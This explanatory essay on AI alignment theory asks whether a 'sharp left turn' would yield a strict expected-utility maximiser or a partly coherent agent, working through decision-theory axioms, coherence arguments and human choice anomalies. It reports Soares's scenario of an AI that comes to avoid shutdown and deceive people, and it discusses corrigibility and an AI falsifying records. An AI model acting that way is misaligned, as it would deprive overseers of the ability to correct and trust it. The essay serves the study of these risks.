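# Would a sharp left turn produce a strict expected utility maximiser or a partly coherent agent?

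## The sharp left turn and expected utility

In AI safety research, a sharp left turn is a predicted transition in which an AI's capabilities generalise far beyond its training, meaning they keep working in situations unlike those in training, while its alignment does not. Alignment is the match between what the system pursues and what its developers intended. The *Sharp Left Turn* entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for this research, adds that the alignment properties that fail to generalise did hold at earlier stages. A system could therefore pass every test its developers set before the transition and fail after it.

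The sharp left turn scenario leaves open what kind of agent would result. It could be a strict expected utility maximiser, an agent whose choices all maximise the probability-weighted average of one fixed utility function over outcomes. A utility function assigns each outcome a number, which represents its rank and how much better or worse it is than other outcomes. The result could also be a partly coherent agent. Like most people, such an agent pursues goals effectively in many settings but has preferences that are incomplete, conflicting or dependent on context.

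### Soares's argument

Nate Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), he guesses that at some point a team will get an AI that generalises well enough to master fields like physics, bioengineering and psychology, and that threatens the world more or less single-handedly. The AI would not need to have been trained specifically for its most skilled feats. Humans reached the Moon without generations of natural selection for rocket engineering, and Soares expects an AI's general skills to carry over in a similar way.

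Soares argues that skills carry over widely because many different training tasks teach a system the same instrumental lessons about how to think accurately and usefully. For example, checking whether a plan will work before acting on it helps in both a video game and a chemistry laboratory. These lessons also rest on a simple logical structure. Soares compares them to the laws of arithmetic, which underlie many separate facts about what happens when people pool and share apples. A learner that has picked up the general law can do sums it never saw in training.

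Soares therefore describes good capabilities as an attractor well. An attractor is a state that a process reaches from many different starting points, as a marble settles at the bottom of a bowl wherever one drops it. On this view, training that pushes hard enough towards competence will eventually produce general competence, even if the trainers do not understand how it works. Natural selection, for example, produced human intelligence without anyone understanding how intelligence works.

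However, the well does not fix what the system optimises for, which remains a free parameter. Knowledge of chemistry is equally useful for curing a disease and for making a poison, so pressure to learn chemistry does not select between the two aims. Soares sees no comparably strong attractor drawing a system's objectives towards the ones its developers prefer.

He also expects growing capability to break alignment that seemed to work. Staying in operation helps with almost any goal, since a system that is switched off achieves very little. Soares illustrates this with a fictional team called OpenMind, which trains AIs in video games and simulations to pursue objectives that the operators describe in English. The AIs let certain characters remove them from a game, refrain from strip-mining in Minecraft, and give correct answers to moral dilemmas. The team concludes that alignment was easy.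 Then one system takes the sharp left turn. OpenMind had also trained it not to convince itself that bad situations are unlikely, and this training generalises well, because accurate beliefs serve any goal. The training to accept shutdown fails, and the system begins to want to avoid shutdown and to deceive people where deception is useful.

When Soares predicts that the turn will happen, he describes himself as "flatly summarizing my point instead of arguing for it". His main evidence is an analogy with human evolution, in which selection for reproductive success produced people who invented condoms. He says he would learn little either way from a language model that answers moral questions as well as it answers other questions. A better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and so could AI passing certain thresholds of capability without a sharp left turn, though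 he cannot specify those thresholds beforehand. Outsiders will find such a prediction hard to check before the event, which Soares acknowledges is inconvenient.

A group of alignment researchers later tried to make the scenario more concrete, and divided it into three claims:

1. Capabilities will generalise far, to many domains for which nobody optimised the system.
2. Alignment techniques that worked earlier will fail during this transition.
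3. Humans will be unable to intervene, either because they do not notice in time or because they notice and cannot make enough progress on alignment.

They treated two stronger versions of the first claim as optional. One is that capabilities in different domains all generalise at the same time, and the other is that they do so in a sudden jump. The turn therefore does not strictly need to be sharp. They suggested that the first claim could come true if a system found a way of learning that outpaces its own training, much as culture lets humans learn faster than their genes change. It might do this by writing documents to itself, for example. A sudden jump could occur if many skills had been improving steadily while one missing skill held them all back. Their example of such a skill is understanding the system's own situation, including how its training and deployment work.

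Expected utility is part of a possible explanation for the first claim. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had argued that general intelligence has a "core", a most effective way of updating beliefs and selecting actions, and that alignment has no such simple core. The group speculated that the core might be consequentialism (choosing actions for their consequences), expected utility maximisation, or just acting for reasons. These descriptions differ greatly in strength. A shopkeeper acts for reasons, and mostly considers consequences, but may still have preferences that fit no utility function. None of the three claims mentions a utility function, and a partly coherent agent could make all three true.

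A commenter on Soares's post granted that accurate thinking and the coherent pursuit of goals both have a logical structure, but asked why an AI should learn the second at about the same time as the first. Someone before the industrial revolution might have reasoned that, because matter and energy are fundamentally the same thing and people would soon harness enormous amounts of energy, people would also soon create enormous amounts of matter. That conclusion does not follow, even though the premises are true, because creating even a small amount of matter takes an enormous amount of energy. Scientific skill and consistent goals might likewise share a deep structure but arrive decades apart, or in systems of very different ability, so the attractor argument by itself does not settle the timing.

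Other critics dispute the claim that objectives have no attractor of their own. Another commenter on the same post expected a trained model to resemble a spread of overlapping subagents, parts with their own preferences that influence the whole agent's choices. Their values would conflict and depend on the situation, and the model would become coherent through something like negotiation among them. The commenter thought this would look much like human moral reflection, and suspected that its pull is stronger than the pull towards capabilities. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, Steven Byrnes's later review of the debate, also sets out the opposite case to Soares's, that alignment generalises farther than capabilities. Byrnes traces part of the disagreement to how much autonomy and supervision each side imagines the AI having, and ends up mostly pessimistic himself.

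### Expected utility

Expected utility theory is the prevailing account of how to choose means to one's ends when the results are uncertain. The calculation, as Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, explains it, weights the utility of each possible outcome by the probability that it occurs and adds up the results. Suppose an agent can have a sure outcome worth 6, or a gamble with a 70% chance of an outcome worth 10 and otherwise an outcome worth 0. The expected utility of the gamble is:

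0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

The gamble is worth 7 and the sure outcome is worth 6, so an expected utility maximiser takes the gamble. If the chance of winning were 50%, the gamble would be worth 5 and the agent would take the sure outcome. At 60%, it would be indifferent.

These numbers measure utility, which need not be proportional to money. Someone who prefers a certain £6 to a 70% chance of £10 does not violate the theory. If £10 has a utility of 10 for that person and £0 has a utility of 0, the gamble has an expected utility of 7, while £6 might have a utility of 8. A single cautious choice is therefore very weak evidence about whether an agent maximises expected utility, and violations show up in the pattern of many choices.

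But where do the numbers come from? In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern started from an agent's preferences and derived the numbers from them. Their theory concerns preferences between lotteries, where a lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. (A sure outcome is a lottery with a probability of 100%.) The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists four axioms, or conditions on those preferences. In words:

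- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent finds the first at least as good as the second, or the second at least as good as the first. If both hold, the agent is indifferent. It never lacks a view.
- Transitivity: if the agent finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then it finds A at least as good as C.
- Continuity: if A is at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. No outcome is so good or so bad that probabilities cannot balance it against the others.
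- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which of the two the agent prefers. If it prefers an apple to a pear, it also prefers "an apple on heads, a banana on tails" to "a pear on heads, a banana on tails".

The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem shows that if an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms, some utility function represents them. This means the agent finds one lottery at least as good as another exactly when the first lottery's expected utility is at least as high as the second's. The continuity axiom provides a way to find the utilities. In the example, we can assign the best outcome a utility of 10 and the worst 0. The middle outcome's utility then depends on the chance of winning at which the agent is indifferent between the gamble and the middle outcome. If that chance is 60%, the middle outcome has a utility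 of 6. The other axioms ensure that utilities found this way fit the rest of the agent's preferences.

The resulting function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit are two scales for the same temperatures. Applying the Celsius-to-Fahrenheit conversion (multiply by 9/5 and add 32) to the example turns 0, 6 and 10 into 32, 42.8 and 50. The gamble is now worth 44.6, which is still more than the sure outcome's 42.8.

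The converse of the theorem also holds, so an agent that violates even one axiom, in even one part of its preferences, has no utility function whose expected value it always maximises. Strict maximisation is therefore a demanding standard, and most possible partly coherent agents fall just short of it.

In another respect, the standard is undemanding. As Thoma notes, expected utility theory rules out certain combinations of preferences but does not prescribe an agent's ends. An agent that cares only about stamps can satisfy it. On many readings of the theory, an agent also doesn't have to calculate anything and only has to act as if it maximised expected utility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers disagree about whether a utility function corresponds to something real, such as strength of desire, or is just a convenient way to represent preferences. The behavioural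 reading matters most for predictions about AI. On that reading, a neural network could count as a strict maximiser even if it contained no table of utilities. Calculating expected utilities at every step would not be enough to make a program a strict maximiser if it used conflicting utility functions in different situations.

The theorem also applies only to agents whose preferences satisfy all four axioms. It does not show that any particular agent, human or artificial, satisfies them, or that training will produce one that does. A prediction that advanced AI will maximise expected utility therefore needs a further argument for why its preferences would come to satisfy them.

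### What the proponents predict

In 2022 Soares described the sharp left turn as a system's slide into the capabilities well, and said that a system does not have to slide very far to do impressive things. He did not say that it becomes a perfect maximiser at the turn. He observed that humans are better than chimpanzees at an enormous variety of skills, yet "they aren't all that lawful in an absolute sense", where lawful means something like conforming to the formal rules of good reasoning and choice. He also described the intelligence he had in mind as the sort of thing that humans have and chimps don't. An AI no more consistent than a person could therefore already have gone through a sharp left turn.

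In a later essay, *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, Soares expects that AIs powerful enough to endanger the world will behave in a way akin to caring about outcomes, but he makes no claim about how they will do so internally. He reasons that developers are trying to build AIs that can steer the future into a narrow band over a long period, for example towards a world in which a cancer cure is printed on a piece of paper. A system that reliably produces such results despite obstacles already behaves as though it cares about them.

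Yudkowsky and Soares make the wider case for general readers in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025). Its thesis, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), is that humans lose control of superhuman AI by default. They predict that training will give AIs internal preferences that could look random to people and be as hard to foresee as the peacock's tail. The book's online supplement contains more of the underlying theory.

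In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, Yudkowsky and Soares restate the attractor argument by dividing the work of intelligence into prediction and steering. As two minds with the same starting information improve, they tend to converge on the same predictions, because there is only one reality to check predictions against, but two minds that are both excellent at steering may pursue entirely different outcomes. They then cite the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, which they take to say, roughly, that anything that pursues some outcomes over others is either inefficient or well described by probabilistic beliefs plus a utility function. The utility function is again a "completely free parameter".

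They use "inefficiency" to mean, very roughly, giving something up for nothing or passing up something free. Their example is Aesop's fox, which leaps for some grapes, fails to reach them and decides they were probably sour. A rabbit that can jump high enough later offers to fetch the grapes for a very small price, and the fox refuses. The fox should have paid if it wanted the grapes all along, and it wasted energy on the leap if it didn't. No simple utility function that stays the same over time fits both choices.

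Yudkowsky and Soares's summary of the theorem goes further than the theorem does. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved a link between the axioms and a utility function, but not that an agent which breaks an axiom must waste anything. That step usually rests on money pumps, which are series of trades that each look acceptable to the agent but together leave it with a sure loss. *There are no coherence theorems* points out that money-pump arguments, unlike theorems, depend on substantive assumptions, some of which may well be false. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that no finite mind can be perfectly efficient, and they draw a more modest lesson than the theorem's conclusion. They hold that a mind that does any nontrivial task very effectively is doing both belief-like and preference-like work, perhaps unconsciously.

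Yudkowsky and Soares also treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree. In *Resources for Chapter 3*, they say an AI "wants" something if it behaves as though it does, steering reliably towards certain outcomes and adapting when circumstances change. *The Road to Wanting* arranges examples along a scale. A thermostat keeps a house between two temperatures, but if its thermometer sticks, it will run the heater forever. Some digger wasps repeat the same inspection of their burrow each time an experimenter moves their prey, up to forty times in one report, while wasps from another colony changed their routine after two or three repetitions. A beaver can probably notice that rotten twigs break, then find better ones. Yudkowsky and Soares compare movement along this scale to a driver's switch from memorising turns to learning the street map, and they say the transition is not all-or-nothing.

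The supplement is less settled on how consistent an AI's preferences would be. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe an AI that wants 200 strange things, including a nonhuman kind of symmetry and code that uses memory elegantly. This AI is a strict expected utility maximiser, because it adds up everything it wants into one score and makes every decision by expected score. They say that any method that trains an AI to use scarce resources efficiently tends to impose this kind of consistency. But they warn that they are not predicting the first superintelligence will work like this. Elsewhere on the page they write that AIs can have "messy, anarchic goals that tug in conflicting directions", and that an AI's goals can change over time.

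"Messy" preferences may be complicated, meaning that they concern many odd things, or inconsistent, meaning that no single utility function fits them. The AI with 200 wants has complicated but consistent preferences. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the preferences of practical AIs to be "wildly complex", which leaves open whether those preferences are consistent. Conflicting goals may also be consistent, if the AI trades them off against each other at a fixed rate. They become inconsistent when that rate changes with the context, or when the AI has no rate for some pairs of options.

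*What are we assuming about utility functions?*, an essay on how the concept enters AI safety, separates two hypotheses. The first is that the first artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI with roughly the full range of human abilities) will behave as if it maximises some utility function. The second is that AI will behave more and more in this way as its capabilities go well beyond human level, unless it already does so fully. Soares's post and the 2025 supplement do not need the first hypothesis. They lean towards the second, with the qualification that a finite mind never becomes a perfect maximiser. They predict an AI that steers effectively towards outcomes its developers did not choose, and whose preferences become more consistent under pressure for efficiency. They give little argument about how strong that pressure is or whether it acts on every kind of inconsistency.

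## What it means to call an agent coherent

Yudkowsky and Soares predict that pressure for efficiency will make an AI's preferences more consistent. Much of the debate over this prediction uses the word "coherent", which can mean at least five things:

- Representability: the agent's behaviour maximises some utility function, over some description of the world.
- Consistent preferences: someone first specifies a limited set of outcomes, such as how many patients a hospital saves. The agent's preferences between those outcomes, and between gambles on them, satisfy the four axioms.
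- Explicit maximisation: the agent contains a utility function and chooses actions by calculating which has the highest expected utility.
- Single-mindedness: the agent pursues one simple goal over a long period.
- Coordination: the agent's parts do not work against each other.

An agent can have some of these properties without the others. For example, a company's departments can cooperate smoothly on a plan that nobody chose by calculating utilities. Arguments about advanced AI fail when their premises support one property but their conclusions depend on another.

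### Why any behaviour maximises some utility function

In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah accepts that a superintelligent agent will look to us like an expected utility maximiser, but argues that we learn nothing from this, because every possible agent looks like one. He is responding to a common argument that starts from the claim that an agent that violates expected utility theory follows a dominated strategy, which means that another available strategy never does worse by the agent's own preferences and sometimes does better. According to the argument, if humans could notice such a failure in a superintelligent agent, the agent could notice it too and would have fixed it. The agent will therefore look to us like an expected utility maximiser, and many people agree that those are dangerous.

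His proof is short. Suppose we know an agent's policy, the rule that determines what it does after every possible history of the world. Let h be the history so far and a an action, and define:

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

Any agent's behaviour maximises a utility function that gives 1 at each step for the action the agent actually takes and 0 for any other. One of Shah's examples is a robot that constantly twitches. Over 100 steps it scores 100 by its own function, while a robot that stops twitching once to pick up a cup scores at most 99. The twitching robot is therefore a perfect utility maximiser, as is an agent that always chooses the action starting with the letter "A" or one that follows a randomly generated list of actions.

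Describing any agent in a predictable world as maximising some utility function is consistent with the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem. Most of the theorem's axioms concern lotteries, but someone who watches such an agent sees only which history it brought about. Without probabilities, the axioms require little more than transitivity, and we can satisfy that by ranking the history that happened above the ones that didn't.

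Knowing that an agent can be represented as maximising some utility function over whole histories doesn't help us predict what it will do, because this rules out no behaviour. Suppose a robot has twitched 100 times. It may twitch again or start building a factory, and some utility function gives the top score to each. We can only find out which function fits by watching what the robot does next.

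Shah disputes the inference from intelligence to goals. He argues that even the twitching robot could in principle be intelligent, since it might contain an accurate model of the world that has no effect on its movements. He agrees that nobody would build such a machine, but anyone who argues from that fact has to examine how people make AI and cannot substitute a theorem about preferences.

Shah expects an agent that maximises an explicitly represented utility function to be goal-directed most of the time, because such a function must be relatively simple, and simple functions are particularly likely to describe goals.

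### Restricting the outcomes

Saying that an agent maximises utility becomes informative once we specify in advance which outcomes it cares about. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Yudkowsky imagines a hospital administrator who has $100 million to spend and cares only about how many lives he saves. If he pays $700,000 to save one life but refuses to pay $400,000 to save another, he could have saved more people with the same money. Unless he wastes money like this, his choices must fit a consistent price per life, at least when each option costs little compared with his budget.

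Robert can have consistent preferences without explicitly maximising anything or having a price in mind. If he accepts every option that costs less than $500,000 per life saved and rejects every option that costs more than $600,000, then prices of $510,000 and $590,000 describe his behaviour equally well.

We can sometimes test whether an agent is consistent without knowing what it wants. In *Coherence of Caches and Agents* (2024), the alignment researcher John Wentworth describes a game in which a player starts with a whole number from 0 to 99 and has ten turns to change it. Only the final number earns points, and the rules can give it any number of them. On each turn the player can add 2, subtract 1, double the number if it is divisible by 5 (otherwise it stays the same), or use a rule that halves an even number but triples an odd one and then adds 1. From 23, the player can reach 22, 25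 or 70, or stay at 23. If the player plays perfectly, having 23 with five turns left is worth as much as having the best of those four numbers with four turns left. This condition, an example of a Bellman equation, holds however many points each final number earns. Wentworth concludes that a program whose stored values violate it does not maximise any utility function over final numbers.

Wentworth and David Lorell prove a related result about behaviour alone in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024). Their agent moves between states and cares only about the state it ends up in. Suppose it can reach every state from every other, but always stays where it is. If the states are rooms, an agent that starts in the kitchen could go to the hall but doesn't, so the kitchen must be worth at least as much as the hall. It also stays in the hall when it starts there, so the two must be worth the same.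 The same holds for every pair of rooms, so this policy is optimal only for an agent that does not care where it ends up. Shah's construction fails here because it rewards movements along the way.

Wentworth and Lorell conclude that calling an agent coherent is a substantive claim when the agent optimises things far away from it, especially in time. They hold that a system that makes and carries out long-term plans must behave approximately like a maximiser of utility over distant results. Their proof assumes that the agent always knows which state it is in, which real agents rarely do, and they note that the proof fails without this assumption.

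A commenter on their post objected that the argument depends mostly on the restriction on outcomes. The commenter granted that a machine that maximises utility over the resources humans care about is probably frightening, but said someone still has to show that building a superintelligence would produce one. Wentworth replied that developers will train systems to use those resources efficiently, though he now prefers to argue from long-range planning. The commenter agreed that a long-range planner is more frightening, but saw a large gap between having preferences about a resource and maximising it. An agent could favour more of a resource and plan far ahead while leaving many pairs of outcomes unranked.

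### Whether real agents have well-defined preferences

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, broadly agrees with Shah and takes the criticism further. He doubts that anyone has a clear account of what consistent preferences would mean for a real agent. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem concerns an agent's preferences at one moment, between hypothetical lotteries with known probabilities. Real agents make a series of actual choices, with uncertain beliefs, and each choice changes the situation. We have to decide what counts as an outcome before we can call those choices consistent.

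Treating an agent's preferences as preferences between snapshots of the world at a single time excludes some reasonable goals. An author may want at least one person to read her book every year for a thousand years, and nobody could tell from a single snapshot whether that happened. Exact snapshots also never recur. Someone who refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later seems inconsistent, but the two snapshots differ because the person is now slightly older and remembers refusing.

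The other candidate is a whole history, which brings back Shah's problem. Ngo considers a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. If only the final location matters, the traveller has wasted $150. If whole histories matter, the traveller may simply prefer to make the round trip. Strange beliefs could also explain the behaviour, because for any limited series of actions we can invent beliefs that would make those actions the best ones available. To rule out such explanations, we have to judge which differences matter and which beliefs are reasonable, and the theorem doesn't settle either question. Ngo prefers to talk about goal-directedness, which is openly a matter of judgement.

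One commenter replied that two histories should count as the same outcome if no optimisation process that might shape an agent, such as training or evolution, is likely to distinguish them. No such process is likely to distinguish one exact sequence of twitches from another, so no utility function over these outcomes can single out the twitching robot's own sequence. Ngo responded that coherence arguments add little once an argument depends on facts about the processes that shape agents.

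In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), written for AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, Katja Grace instead looks for preferences inside the agent. She imagines two couples in parked cars. One couple is happy to sit there. The other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea, so neither partner lets the car move. Both cars stay still, but we would expect the one with the conflict inside to behave differently later. An AI's internal preferences could likewise conflict even if some utility function fits everything it has done so far.

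Ngo objects that Grace has not escaped the problem, because she still defines a preference partly by the actions it tends to produce. He compares utility to a video game character's health points. We can prove theorems about health points, and they have some connection to real health, but nobody knows how to count them in a person. Another researcher replies that a workable system of health points would be a major advance for doctors deciding whom to treat first. Ngo accepts that it could help with such decisions, but not with designing an artificial liver, which requires knowing how livers work. He thinks designing an AI is more like designing the liver.

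Yudkowsky's argument does not require real agents to match the theory perfectly. In a debate with Ngo, quoted in *Agency and Coherence*, he describes a powerful system as "an imperfect bounded shadow of a higher unbounded structure". In his view, the higher structure is utility, and the system gets its power from resembling it.

Ngo's objection is strong against predicting an AI's behaviour from the theorem alone, but weaker against an experiment in which the experimenter defines the outcomes beforehand. A psychologist can offer people the same gambles in different orders and treat their slightly different memories as irrelevant. With a language model, an experimenter can even restart the conversation, so the model has no record of its earlier choice. The result will depend on which outcomes the experimenter picked, but the model can still fail the test.

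### Preferences about outcomes and preferences about how one acts

Suppose a restaurant customer prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. The customer is about to get a mushroom slice, pays a penny to switch to pineapple, then switches for free to onion and back to mushroom. Yudkowsky says the customer has lost a penny and gained nothing. Byrnes points out in *Consequentialism and corrigibility* (2021) that this assumes the customer cares which pizza arrives in the end. A customer who enjoys making the waiter run back and forth has gained that enjoyment for the penny.

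Byrnes uses the example to separate preferences about future outcomes from preferences about how one acts. The first kind depends on the state of the world after a course of action, usually long after, while the second can also depend on what happens along the way. The difference matters for AI safety because an AI might want humans to "wind up in control" or to "remain in control". A plan that takes all power from humans and returns it decades later would satisfy only the first goal.

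Byrnes sketches an AI that gives each plan one score for how many paperclips it would produce and another for how well it fits the idea that humans remain in control, then combines the two. He hopes such an AI would be corrigible, meaning it would let people shut it down or change its goals. He considers it an open question how the AI would handle strange situations in which the idea of human control breaks down.

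One commenter doubted that the two kinds of preference differ, because the future contains records of the past. If a logbook recorded every event, an AI could satisfy a preference about how it acts by caring only about what is in the book at the end. Byrnes replied that an AI that could falsify the book would do so, and would look like an agent that cares only about results. If nobody could falsify it, the book would be the way the AI cares about its conduct.

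In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes says he strongly expects a superintelligence to have some preferences about future outcomes, because such preferences let an agent accomplish ambitious things. He thinks it could also have preferences about how it acts, and pursue them just as cleverly. For example, someone who sincerely wants to be a good friend thinks hard about how to be one, and doesn't treat friendship as a rule with loopholes to exploit. Byrnes originally said that Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to care only about outcomes, but added a caveat after a commenter disputed this reading.

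An agent can care about how it acts and still be coherent. If Byrnes's paperclip AI always combines its two scores in the same way and ranks gambles by their expected combined score, it is a strict expected utility maximiser. By contrast, a customer who cares only about pizza can have circular preferences, which are incoherent. Evidence that an AI cares about honesty for its own sake would therefore not show that it is only partly coherent.

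### Five examples

Representability applies to everything, so the table leaves it out.

| Example | Consistent preferences | Explicit maximisation | Single-mindedness | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes, over room temperatures, while its sensor works | No | One goal, but no planning | Yes |
| Chess engine | Yes, over win, draw and loss | Approximately | Only within a game | Yes |
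| Large firm | Partly | In some departments | Loosely | Partly |
| Person who keeps promises | Depends on the person and the outcomes | Rarely | No | Partly |
| Paperclip maximiser | Yes | Usually | Yes | Yes |

A thermostat does well on coherence because it has almost no opportunity to be inconsistent. It never chooses between gambles, so most of the axioms of expected utility theory don't apply to it.

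A chess engine scores positions, searches ahead and plays the move that leads to the best score, but it violates the two-player version of Wentworth's condition. If its scores satisfied that condition in every position through the end of the game, they would give the true result of each position under perfect play, and the engine would have solved chess. It can beat any human without coming close to solving the game. The engine always ranks a win above a draw and a draw above a loss, so the violation comes from its calculations. A commenter on Byrnes's post noted that a game-playing program also looks as though it cares about obeying the rules, when its programmers have given it no way to make an illegal move.

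In a large firm, one division may pay £500 to save an hour of staff time while another refuses to pay £50. The firm could save more hours for the same money, just as Robert could have saved more lives. A company with 10,000 employees probably has more of this waste than it had with ten, but it can also do far more, so capability can grow while coordination declines.

A comment on *Coherence of Caches and Agents* introduces Bob, who wants to get out of debt eventually and also to act with honour and integrity at all times. Suppose he could clear his debt by breaking a promise, and refuses. He seems to prefer debt if we consider only his finances, but his choice makes sense if we also consider whether he kept his word. He would still violate the continuity axiom if he refused any risk of breaking his word, even one in a billion, in exchange for near-certain freedom from debt, because continuity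 requires that some risk be small enough for him to accept. And if he weighs promises heavily on some days and lightly on others, no fixed utility function fits his choices.

The paperclip maximiser is a hypothetical AI that wants as many paperclips as possible and nothing else. It has all five properties, which makes it a misleading model of strict maximisers in general. The AI with 200 strange wants in Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement is just as strict but not single-minded.

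### Strict and partly coherent agents

From here on, a strict expected utility maximiser is an agent with consistent preferences in the sense defined above. Given its beliefs, all its choices maximise the expected value of one fixed utility function over outcomes specified beforehand. The outcomes may include facts such as whether someone kept a promise, as long as they are described so that some possible behaviour would violate the axioms.

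A partly coherent agent is also effective in many settings, but because of its preferences, no single utility function over the specified outcomes fits all its choices. Miscalculation alone does not make an agent partly coherent, and neither does error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variation between repeated attempts. An agent that falls short only through such mistakes counts as approximately strict. In practice the two kinds of agent can be hard to tell apart, because an agent that picks A today and B tomorrow may have made a mistake or changed its ranking. Extra computing time can help to distinguish them, since it brings a chess engine's moves closer to the ones that win but need not settle how much a promise is worth to Bob.

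## Humans as capable agents with inconsistent preferences

In his 2022 argument, Soares called human evolution "the one real example of intelligence being developed" that anyone could study. Humans build aircraft, cure diseases and reason about subjects their ancestors never encountered. But they also make choices that no single utility function fits, as economists and psychologists have recorded since the 1950s.

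### The Allais choices

The French economist Maurice Allais published the best-known example in 1953. It consists of two separate choices. In the first, a person can have:

- A: $1 million for certain
- B: a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing

In the second, the person can have:

- C: an 11% chance of $1 million, and otherwise nothing
- D: a 10% chance of $5 million, and otherwise nothing

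Most people prefer A to B and D to C, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Each preference looks sensible by itself. Someone might choose A because it would be awful to end up with nothing after turning down a guaranteed $1 million, and D because a 10% chance is nearly as good as an 11% chance, while $5 million is much better than $1 million.

But no utility function fits both answers. Let u(0), u(1) and u(5) be the utilities of getting nothing, $1 million and $5 million. Someone who maximises expected utility and prefers A to B must have:

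u(1) > 0.10 × u(5) + 0.89 × u(1) + 0.01 × u(0)

Subtracting 0.89 × u(1) from both sides gives:

0.11 × u(1) > 0.10 × u(5) + 0.01 × u(0)

Preferring D to C requires:

0.10 × u(5) + 0.90 × u(0) > 0.11 × u(1) + 0.89 × u(0)

Subtracting 0.89 × u(0) from both sides gives:

0.10 × u(5) + 0.01 × u(0) > 0.11 × u(1)

This is the opposite of what the first answer required. If we set u(0) to 0 and u(1) to 1, for example, the first answer means u(5) is less than 1.1 and the second means it is more than 1.1. Ordinary caution about money can't explain both answers, because caution only changes the three utilities, and no values for them are consistent with both answers.

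We can see which axiom the answers violate by imagining a draw from 100 numbered tickets:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| D | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

In each choice, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever option the person picks. The two choices differ only in that these tickets pay $1 million in the first and nothing in the second. Under the independence axiom, a payoff shared by both options should not affect which one a person prefers, so anyone who prefers A to B should also prefer C to D.

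Some philosophers defend the common answers by describing the outcomes in more detail. If getting nothing after turning down a certain million includes regret, it is a different outcome from simply getting nothing, and a utility function can then fit both answers. But if we may split an outcome in two whenever a choice looks inconsistent, a utility function can fit any set of choices, just as one fits the twitching robot's behaviour.

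The philosopher Lara Buchak keeps the outcomes as they are and changes the formula. In her theory, risk-weighted expected utility, an agent starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement on it. The agent weights each improvement by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. If r(p) equals p, the result is ordinary expected utility. Now suppose that r(p) equals p², and that the three utilities are 0, 1 and 2. The options are then worth:

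- A: 1
- B: 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901
- C: 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121
- D: 0.10² × 2 = 0.02

This agent chooses A and D every time. If the outcomes are amounts of money, it is only partly coherent, because no utility function fits its choices. But it follows one fixed rule and is perfectly predictable, so a partly coherent agent need not be erratic.

The Allais pattern is much more common in some experiments than in others. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, reviewed 81 experiments from 29 studies and concluded that the pattern is fragile. It is most likely when the prizes are large and hypothetical and the middle prize is close to the top one, and it tends to reverse under some other conditions. In a later experiment, 147 people in Germany made two choices of this type for modest sums of real money. About 41% violated expected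 utility theory, but the violations were split fairly evenly between Allais's pattern and its opposite. Careless errors could produce such a split, so a pair of Allais answers from one person is only weak evidence about that person's preferences.

### Describing the same choice in two ways

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found an inconsistency that is harder to defend. They asked people to imagine that a disease is expected to kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes to fight it. One group chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving all 600, with a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of this group, 72% chose the certain option. Another group chose between the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Either 400 people would die for certain, or there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that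 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain option.

The two groups faced the same choice, since saving 200 people out of 600 means that 400 die. If the groups were otherwise alike, at least half of these people would have answered differently if they had read the other description. No utility function over the number of survivors is consistent with that. Someone could avoid the contradiction by caring about the wording itself, but hardly anyone would say that a questionnaire's wording matters more than whether 200 people live or die.

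These effects appear in many countries. In *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues (2020) asked 4,098 people in 19 countries Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 questions about money, which include a version of the Allais choices. Most of the original patterns reappeared, though some were weaker.

### Why inconsistency can be cheap

Making preferences consistent may take more effort than it is worth. This idea belongs to bounded rationality, the study of how agents choose with limited time, information and computing power. The economist Herbert Simon observed that people often "satisfice", meaning they take a good enough option and stop looking for the best one.

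Some preferences would take an enormous amount of computation to act on consistently. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) give the example of someone who prefers road networks on which a salesperson can visit every town for less than a certain cost. To find out whether a network qualifies, this person may have to search for a round trip below that cost, and with 20 towns there are about 60 quadrillion round trips. Looking at the map and guessing is far quicker, but guesses about different maps may contradict each other.

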